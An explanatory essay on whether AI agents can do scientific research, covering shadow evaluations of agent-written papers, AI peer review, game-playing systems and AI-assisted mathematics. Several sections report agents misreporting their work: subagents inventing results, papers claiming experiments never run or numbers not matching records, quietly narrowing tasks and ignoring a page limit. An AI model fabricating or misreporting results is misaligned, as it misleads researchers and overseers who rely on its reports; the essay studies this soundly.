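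The agent's handling of evidence was mixed. In the last run, it tested whether satellite data helped match similar wetlands, and its draft reported a gain that a reader might well have believed. But scrambled data had produced changes just as large, and the agent had ignored a rule it had written for this case. After the reviewing model pointed this out, the agent changed its conclusion to say it had not established any gain.

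Fujimura concludes that such agents most need to improve at choosing questions that matter. Lao Mein's list had the same weak point at its fourth step, where the academic picks a hypothesis. Although the agent is called autonomous, people still influenced its choice of questions. During development, Fujimura told it to work on computer science, and it chose topics such as temporary data storage. When he removed that restriction and suggested societal problems, 14 of its next 15 ideas were about society, and it chose to study pollutants in drinking water.

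### Can AI reviewers judge papers?

In October 2026 Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard published a comparison, not yet peer reviewed, that strongly favours AI reviewers over human ones. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to comment on drafts before submission, and had Claude Opus review the same papers. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared the reviews and preferred Claude's every time. Three former journal editors looked at ten pairs and preferred Claude's review in 87% of their judgments.

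An AI judge may favor AI-written reviews because of their style. According to *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, King and Worthington tested this by having Claude rewrite the human reviews in its own style without changing the arguments. The human reviews still lost every comparison. They also lost when the reviews were of similar length. Another test checked individual statements against the papers and found that 15.9% of the human reviewers' statements were wrong, compared with 5.5% of Claude's. A model did the checking, but people who reviewed 90 of its verdicts agreed with 87.

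The weakest part of the study is its reliance on editors who read the reviews without rereading the papers. They could tell which review seemed more useful, but not always which was right. In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave calls the study provocative but thinks it claims too much. He had a newer Claude model review it using the study's own prompt, and the model recommended a major revision.

For AI-written papers, the more important limitation is that rapidPeer's reviewers try to improve a draft, not decide whether it should be published. Listing a paper's faults is a different skill from judging whether they outweigh its merits. The Automated Reviewer let through half of the rejected papers, and the Harvard study does not show that a model that writes better comments would avoid this. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), James Zou, who studies AI reviewing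 at Stanford, says that AI is very good at spotting gaps but that judgment calls still need people.

AI is good at finding some kinds of errors in papers. In 2008, researchers planted errors in medical trial papers, and human reviewers found 27% of them. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a new study in which Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors in the same papers. The human figure is probably too low, because nobody had asked the reviewers to list every error, and some may have stopped once they found a reason to reject the paper. Even so, the weakest of the 15 models tested found more than half.

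The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, on which ScientistTwo's best figure depends, has a mixed record. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a finding that its scores agree with a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers agree with each other, which is a low standard because people often disagree. Carnegie Mellon researchers who make a competing tool had scientists assess the Stanford tool's comments one by one, and its precision was 59.8%, compared with 95.5% for their own. They have an obvious interest in the result, and poor comments don't necessarily mean poor scores.

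Human review is also becoming harder to separate from AI review. A detector classified about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-written. ICML rejected about 500 papers that year because each had an author who used AI to review for the conference after agreeing not to. If the AI Scientist's team repeated its workshop test today, some of the "human" scores might come from a language model.

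## AI-written papers graded by experts on the question

Conference reviewers often have only a few hours for a paper and may specialize in a different topic. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used graders who knew the question much better. They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as if they were reviewing for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation* because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing it.

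The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question. The organisers also report every run, including failures. The drawback is that each review takes an expert days, so Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, both submitted to NeurIPS 2026.

### Two questions, six days

The first question was about the "personas" of language models, their stable patterns of behaviour. The agent had to find out whether people can measure and control these patterns as positions in a "trait space" by changing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute, who co-wrote the original paper, helped set up the test.

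The second question, from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and his co-authors, was about TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables such as clinical or financial records. Its accuracy drops without warning when new data no longer resemble the examples it has seen. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has fallen, but not when the data have changed without affecting accuracy. The alarm could not use the new data's correct answers, which in practice often arrive late or never.

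Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit to use the model, further credit for experiments on rented processors, and full access to the web. Each could also hand work to *subagents*, additional agents it started itself. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools, including the Stanford reviewer that judged ScientistTwo's papers.

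People intervened three times. They worked around a bug in OpenClaw, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite their papers because the first versions were unreadable. They didn't suggest any research ideas.

### The grades

Both authors rejected the papers.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
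| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

In the TabPFN run, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and found that none worked better than simpler methods. It concluded that no internal signal could help, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". The paper recommended an alarm based on the model's confidence in its predictions, but he thought this copied published work. The alarm also did much worse on real changes in the data than on artificial ones. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a harmful change above a harmless one, was 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

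The Personas agent studied five traits it had apparently picked by hand, including formality and cheerfulness. It trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words associated with it. Africa pointed out that this could overstate the agent's control over the trait, since a model may pick up the vocabulary without otherwise changing. He also found the writing so dense and hedged that it was often unclear what the agent had done.

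The papers had some value. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The Personas agent found that training on only the *style* of such answers didn't have this effect, which Africa considered a significant finding. Nguyen said the signals in the TabPFN paper haven't worked in his own experience either. The TabPFN agent's individual negative results may therefore be correct, though its general conclusion doesn't follow from them.

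### Where the agents succeeded

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, collected outside reviews by email and typeset complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle that needed a person. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question about this expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

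OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports weaker results in engineering. The company estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The two findings are compatible if agents often fail at first and then recover. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents six days, and errors that crash a program are easy to notice.

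Kirgis and colleagues also checked the logs and code and found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. The agents started with attractive claims and abandoned them when the tests came out badly, which is nearly the opposite of Lao Mein's imagined academic, who tries many hypotheses and keeps the one with the lowest *p*-value.

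### Five ways of failing

The failures came from decisions about the research. Members of the team summarise the work in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They say they spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs, and they describe five kinds of failure.

The agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable paper needs. In the Personas run, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. When the first method gave some positive results, the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents relied on small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. They started with their most ambitious ideas, so these weak tests eliminated the best ideas first.

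The agents also responded unimaginatively to problems in their research design. The AI reviews found many of the faults that the human graders later raised, including the hand-picked traits. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, where a researcher might have designed a stronger experiment. Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. The agents' own referee never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision.

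A third failure was that neither agent started over after reaching a dead end. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours and never tried a new one, although it had more than a hundred hours left. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not exist. The task may have encouraged this by requiring a paper and offering no way to give up. Still, the agent could have started a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but it rarely used subagents this way.

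The agents were also poor at managing time and money. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the two runs used only $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own referee rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing how long work takes, and so fail to account for an agent's ability to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

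Finally, the agents gradually stopped following instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had one paid credit for refine.ink, the best reviewing tool available to it, and one agent never used its credit.

The last two problems look easier to fix, since ordinary software can reject a ten-page paper or restart an agent that stops early. The first three are harder because they involve deciding what to do when an idea seems to have failed. Some team members blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into early conclusions.

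The Stanford reviewer was the most lenient of the tools and recommended accepting early drafts of these papers. The agents gave this recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Experts then scored the papers 1 and 2 out of 6, so the tool's approval of most of ScientistTwo's papers is weaker evidence that those papers are good. The agents' own referee was stricter, but both papers were bad, so its rejections don't show whether it would have recognised a good one.

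### The same question with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check that the scaffold was not the cause of the problem, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. If the agent stopped early, the software sent it a new review and made it continue.

This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly a hundred hours unused. It used most of the money to test hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. Its experiments were again too small to support firm conclusions, it made no new contribution, and its figures were badly formatted. But it recorded its hypotheses in advance, reported a negative result honestly, and found a real dataset in which the data had changed over time or between settings, whereas the Opus agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

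The original authors' published reviews cover only the two Opus papers, so this comparison depends on the team's own reading. The comparison suggests that budgeting varies with the model and scaffold, while hasty testing of ideas is a more general problem.

### How much do two rejections show?

Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their co-authors before the main runs. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. Individual answers ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Seven respondents named creativity and judgment as the most likely cause of failure, which fits the results.

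The two rejections hardly test the 30% forecast. If each paper independently had a 30% chance of success, both would fail 49% of the time (0.7²). Even an agent that succeeded on 78% of such questions would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The grades are more informative than the number of rejections, because neither paper came close to acceptance.

The standard was also well above the median submission, which a leading conference rejects, and a middling journal might have been more lenient. But NeurIPS reserves a score of 1 for fundamental problems, such as serious errors or results that are already known, and gives a 3 to solid work that narrowly misses acceptance. The agents' papers were therefore probably worse than the median submission, though two graders are too few to establish this precisely.

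Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, though the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and each had his own solution in mind. Africa even remarked, in an aside he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". But the agents' own referee, which saw only the finished papers and had no rival solution to defend, raised many of the same objections.

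The team's views could have influenced which questions it chose and how it read the logs. Two core members, Kapoor and Narayanan, argue that AGI is not a milestone and acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They recruited co-authors who disagree with them, and they want critics to help run future tests.

Stronger models may also write better papers. Extended reasoning helped Opus 4.8, which in trial runs without it produced papers too poor to send to the graders. The team could not fairly test Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. The team plans to repeat shadow evaluations regularly with new models.

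### More questions and newer models

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger experiment that resembles a shadow evaluation but uses an AI grader. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The proposals covered fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and all required only computation. One was to find how much hardware noise a quantum computing method could tolerate before its output failed. The scientists also specified what a successful paper would have to establish, and the agents received these conditions at the start.

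Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. A paper had to meet three requirements:

- integrity, which rules out invented work and claims that nobody can verify;
- completeness, which means that the paper and code contain everything the grader needs;
- sufficiency, which means that the work meets the scientist's own standard for success.

None of the 135 papers met all three, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons were claims about work the agent hadn't done, contradictions between the paper and its code, and numbers that didn't match the experimental records. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed.

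One of those six ran on Opus 4.8, the model whose reports Kirgis and colleagues had found honest. The findings probably differ partly because the two studies used different standards. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception, and their main agent had instructions to check its subagents. Lee and colleagues required a paper to pass every item on an integrity checklist, so a paper could fail over a careless mismatch between its text and code. They describe the 114 papers as "not honest", which is too strong for errors of that kind but fair for experiments that never took place.

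Requiring a paper to pass every item is a harsh rule in general. On a hypothetical checklist of 30 items, a paper with an independent 95% chance of passing each item would pass them all only 21% of the time. Zero successes in 15 attempts is also compatible with any one agent having a true success rate of up to about 18%. Still, Lee and colleagues found familiar weaknesses in the agents, which checked their own work too leniently, backtracked too little and quietly reduced the scope of the task. Many also stopped before finishing, so the software relaunched them for up to five rounds.

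The grader was GPT-6 Astra, which also had the best integrity record. A model might overlook errors in its own papers if they are the kinds it tends to make. More generally, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), evidence that agents misreport their work comes almost entirely from expert reviews or a single AI judge, and no known study has compared an AI judge's verdicts, claim by claim, with those of people who did not know its answers.

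*Beyond fabrication* cites a benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which about 80% of the inspected cases contained invented or invalid experimental results. It also cites an independent evaluation of the AI Scientist that found made-up numbers and experiments that did not support the paper's conclusions. The AI Scientist's success at a workshop is weak evidence that its work is free of faults that don't show in the manuscript.

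Results from the research group Epoch AI are also negative. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### A better record in theoretical work

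Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), two researchers at Purdue University, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, they gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, but no scientific ideas, and told them to make correct, useful progress and not to stop. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, formal proofs and draft papers in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that AI could already take over much of the ordinary theoretical work in fields like these.

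They have found no major scientific error so far, but they have checked only part of the output and estimate that a full review would take months. They don't claim that everything is correct or new. They also judged the work themselves, without the independent grading that gives the shadow evaluations much of their value. The most reliable results are the proofs that software verified step by step.

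The difference between theory and experiment may explain much of the disagreement. Proving a theorem doesn't require deciding which data to collect, and a program can sometimes verify the proof completely. In the Personas and TabPFN projects, the agents had to decide whether a test was strong enough to justify abandoning an idea, which no program could settle. The instructions also differed. Agents told never to stop can't declare a weak project finished, although the GPT-5.6 Sol run shows that forcing an agent to continue doesn't make it choose better experiments.

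Gusev and Bernal Neira also warn that a failure shows only what a particular model could not do at a particular time. OpenAI's figures support this. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A NeurIPS paper takes months of work, much longer than these tasks, so the trend can't be used to predict when agents will pass a shadow evaluation, but it does make the results for Opus 4.8 a poor guide to models released a year later.

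### Which of the nine steps can AI do?

These experiments are good evidence for some parts of Lao Mein's list and poor evidence for others. Agents can search the literature, turn results into an abstract and produce a full manuscript, which covers the fifth step and most of the sixth. The quality of the manuscript is less certain, since the Personas paper had no charts of its results and cited only 16 works, while the original authors' paper cited 52.

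The second step includes finding suitable public data, and the evidence on this is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol found a useful real dataset, but the Opus agents used artificial data for nearly everything. None of the experiments tested the third step, applying for funding. The ninth step, suggesting follow-up experiments, also remains largely untested, because Lee and colleagues took their directions from scientists.

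The fourth step, choosing a hypothesis, is still the main difficulty. Both graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents were much worse at testing those ideas fairly and finding better ones. This suggests that a list of promising ideas is weak evidence of research ability, because much of the skill is in what a researcher does after the first disappointing result.

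In the seventh step, the author revises the paper to satisfy reviewers. The agents did this diligently, but mostly by adding qualifications. That might be enough for a journal that wants a few more citations, as in Lao Mein's description, but it could not satisfy Africa or Nguyen, who mainly objected to the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them.

The agents went from a question to a finished paper without anyone stepping in to fix the research, which supports the premise that AI can do the steps one after another. But people had chosen the question, and a poor decision in the first day or two limited everything that followed. More rounds of checking and rewriting made the papers more careful but did not fix the research.

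## Abilities in which machines already exceed people

Machines have outperformed people at some kinds of mental work for more than a century, although AI agents were still making poor decisions about research in 2026. The oldest examples are arithmetic and record-keeping, though people still had to decide what to count and why. For the United States census of 1890, Herman Hollerith's machines counted holes in punched cards, one card per person, much faster than clerks could by hand. ENIAC, an electronic computer from 1945, did about 5,000 additions a second.

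The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, says that people a century ago would probably have counted quick calculation and a good memory as part of intelligence. Once computers had both, people changed the standard, as Newman says they do with tests. Smith also notes that plain calculation contributed to research long before modern AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours can colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to a long but finite list of cases, which a computer checked. Some mathematicians were uneasy because nobody could check the proof by hand.

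### Chess, Go and protein structures

A traditional chess program works through possible sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to, and picks the move with the best outcome against the opponent's best replies. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ this way in May 1997, examining up to 200 million positions a second on chips IBM had designed for chess. Its programmers wrote the scoring rules with advice from grandmasters. A person had to move its pieces on the board.

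The same approach failed at Go, which has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess. Nobody could write good rules for scoring a Go position. AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, learned to judge positions from examples. One neural network suggested promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search explored the moves that looked best. The networks trained on records of human games and then on games the program played against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

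A successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Its method was more general than Deep Blue's, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the Go network could not play chess. Go programs can also have weaknesses that no comparable human player would have. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by slowly encircling its stones while playing decoy moves elsewhere on the board. He learned the tactic from software that researchers had built to search for such weaknesses.

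Protein structure prediction is a different case because nobody could do it by thought alone. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists used to spend months or years finding that shape in the laboratory. In CASP, a regular contest, programs predict the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, using proteins whose structures are known but not yet public. In the 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 far outperformed the other programs. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and predictions that score above 90 are roughly as accurate as laboratory measurements.

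AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are often close together in the folded shape. The program learned to use such clues from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. It usually outputs a single static shape, so it is much less useful for working out how a protein moves or what a small mutation does to it, and biologists still have to decide which proteins are worth studying.

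### Cicero

Cicero, the Meta program that led Lao Mein to predict automated research, seemed less narrow because it could talk. It plays Diplomacy, a game in which seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Players negotiate in private and then all move at once, so a player who can't win allies will usually lose. In 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

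Cicero's planning system predicted what the other players would do, based on the board and the conversation, and chose moves for Cicero and the player it was talking to. A language model wrote messages to fit those plans, and filters removed messages that made no sense or revealed too much. The language model had learned from the messages in tens of thousands of earlier games.

Cicero placed in the top 10% of an online Diplomacy league, which is strong play but well short of superhuman. The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, so a skilled negotiator could gain less by talking. Cicero's planning system was also a strong player on its own, so the results can't show how much persuasion contributed to its success.

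Cicero's fluent English made it look more general than it was. It planned only for Diplomacy, which has a fixed set of legal moves and a known way of scoring, and neither its language model nor its planner could have planned an experiment. Lao Mein was right that language models would soon do many more tasks, but Cicero was weak evidence for this, and models that weren't built for a particular game provided better evidence.

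### How fast do machines pass through the human range?

Data collected by Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed nearly the opposite of what some people expect, which is that AI will move from the level of a poor human performer to beyond the best one almost at once. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses the argument for this expectation in *where the falling einstein meets the rising mouse*. It holds that all humans have very similar brains, so the gap between a dull person and Einstein should be tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and any person. A machine might therefore take decades to reach the bottom of the human range and then pass the top within a year. Alexander had found this convincing until Grace collected her data.

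Chess programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Go programs took more than 30 years, from before 1987 to 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Korzekwa (2020) gives about 21 years for StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy video game. The quickest case was ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a photograph, which took three years according to AI Impacts (2020).

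| Task | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human beginner | Superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Human beginner | Superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Human beginner | Superhuman | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained human | Trained human | 3 years |

The chess figure describes a slow climb. Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882 for the best rating any human has reached. Crossing that range in 49 years means gaining about 42 points a year. A player who is *d* points stronger than an opponent can expect to score

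1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half. For *d* = 42 this is 0.56, so a typical program would have scored only 56% against one from the year before. The climb also ended years after Deep Blue's victory. Kasparov drew matches against two leading programs in 2003, and one win over a champion in a six-game match doesn't prove that machines are reliably better.

The first chess programs to play a full game already played like beginners, so chess programs were never below the human range. The argument about mice and Einstein doesn't account for how much practice matters in such games. A novice and a grandmaster may have similar brains and still be 2,000 rating points apart.

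The ImageNet figure covers only the gap between untrained and trained people, which is probably much narrower than the gap between a beginner and the best player. The end dates are debatable. For example, the StarCraft program that beat professionals in 2018 could issue bursts of commands faster than human hands can. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes an attempt to extend the comparison to other tasks, but developers had tested some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs reached beginner level.

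AI Impacts collected these figures in 2020, before general-purpose language models could do much. Mathematics is the most important case since then.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result on about 9% of the problems. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to *Scientific American*, as cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The standard procedure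 had exceptions, and people edited one of the most important papers to make it easier to read.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts contain claimed solutions to several famous problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results.

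The best check available for most of these results is Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. An author writes out every step in Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. By late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but thought some unverified proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

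A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

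Much of the writing was also poor. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. So a correct result from this collection might do badly in peer review.

It is also unclear who chose the questions. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected that the model had. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the model did think of them, that would be some evidence of the ability that Fujimura found lacking in his agents. Sutherland also wants the company to publish the thousands of problems on which the model failed,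 which would show the limits of its ability.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend this function to nearly all complex numbers. It equals zero at the negative even integers, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. This matters because the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let π(*x*) be the number of primes up to *x*, and Li(*x*) a standard estimate of it. If the hypothesis is true, then for all *x* above about 2,700

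|π(*x*) − Li(*x*)| < √*x* · ln *x* / 8π

For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed a weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. That would replace √*x* in the error with roughly *x*^(7/8), which is about 32 billion instead of one million when *x* is a trillion. The result would still have been a major advance, because nobody had proved such a limit for any number below 1.

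On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. A day later the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement.

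A proof in Lean can still mislead if the theorem it proves isn't the famous problem, or if the checking software has a bug. To address the first risk, the two groups compared the theorem with the library's own statement of the hypothesis. To reduce the second, they ran several independent checkers, two of which have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. All 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian report that draws on Sutherland's log of the checks.

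Anthropic researchers then used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking that version on 26 November and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Many newspapers reported that a written version would fill 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later said this was a joke.

The proof is therefore much better established than most of the October manuscripts. It also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, though not all the wider versions that interest mathematicians. It still lacks a complete human explanation. Rubinstein has drafted 265 pages of one with help from three AI systems, but it is unfinished. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether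 to award its prize. The prize rules require general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

### What Alpöge contributed

Alpöge's own note is the main source on who did what. The project started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method relies on a technique from calculus that has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the project towards a comparable setting for the real problem, where a chain of transformations called theta lifts could replace the calculus technique.

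Claude then supplied many of the crucial steps. Alpöge singles out its suggestion to use a chain of length √*X* for a sum over the first *X* numbers. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as writing that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

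Claude did not prove the hypothesis alone. Alpöge has a doctorate from Princeton, had wanted to solve this problem since childhood, and chose the approach. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out that he has not disclosed his prompts or how much computing he used, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how much his contribution mattered. He also works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and had gone public the day before. Unlike the computer checks, the account of the collaboration depends on people being honest.

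AI progressed in mathematics faster than almost everyone expected. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 16 months later. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, had put the chance of AI or anyone else solving another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 at 10%, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Terence Tao of UCLA, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

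Sixteen months is a small fraction of the time chess programs needed, but the two figures measure different things. An Elo rating reflects average results against many opponents, while the mathematical dates mark the best results anyone has announced. The second of those results had expert help, and OpenAI published nothing from about nine in ten of its October problems. The slow climbs in chess and Go show that machines can take a long time to pass through the human range, but they are a poor guide to how long a general model will take at a task whose answers a computer can check.

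### What a superhuman skill shows

People draw two opposite conclusions from achievements like these. One is that a machine that beats everyone at something very hard must be intelligent in general. Chess refutes this. Whether a success is evidence of general ability depends on how likely it would be without that ability:

odds after the success = odds before × P(success | general ability) / P(success | no general ability)

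Before anyone had built a strong chess program, it was reasonable to think that a machine without general intelligence was unlikely to play chess well. Deep Blue showed that a fast search with good scoring rules was enough, so strong chess play can be at most weak evidence that a machine has general intelligence. It may even be evidence against it, since all people have general intelligence and all of them would lose to a chess program on a phone.

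Superhuman skills are harder to dismiss as evidence of general ability when one model has many of them. When each skill needed its own machine, there was good reason to doubt that such skills showed anything general, since each might have relied on its own shortcut. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that the olympiad model was a general-purpose language model with "very little" training specific to the contest. A year earlier, DeepMind had needed systems built for mathematics to win silver. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra, which it sells for ordinary office work and programming, produced new results on old problems in fields from geometry to cryptography.

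Suppose a sceptic thinks any one success has a 50% chance of being due to a shortcut. If ten successes are independent, the chance that shortcuts explain them all is about 0.1%. But if the same shortcut could explain all ten, the chance is still 50%. Success at ten tasks of the same kind is therefore much weaker evidence than success at ten different kinds of task.

Machines may succeed at both mathematics and programming because software can mark the answers, which makes both easy to train for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of AI, concludes from the Riemann proof that the methods behind it should work for anything with a definite test. He thinks this includes making AI better at building AI. Williams, by contrast, raises the possibility that such skill will not carry over far beyond abstract fields, leaving models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics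 but struggle to plan a wedding.

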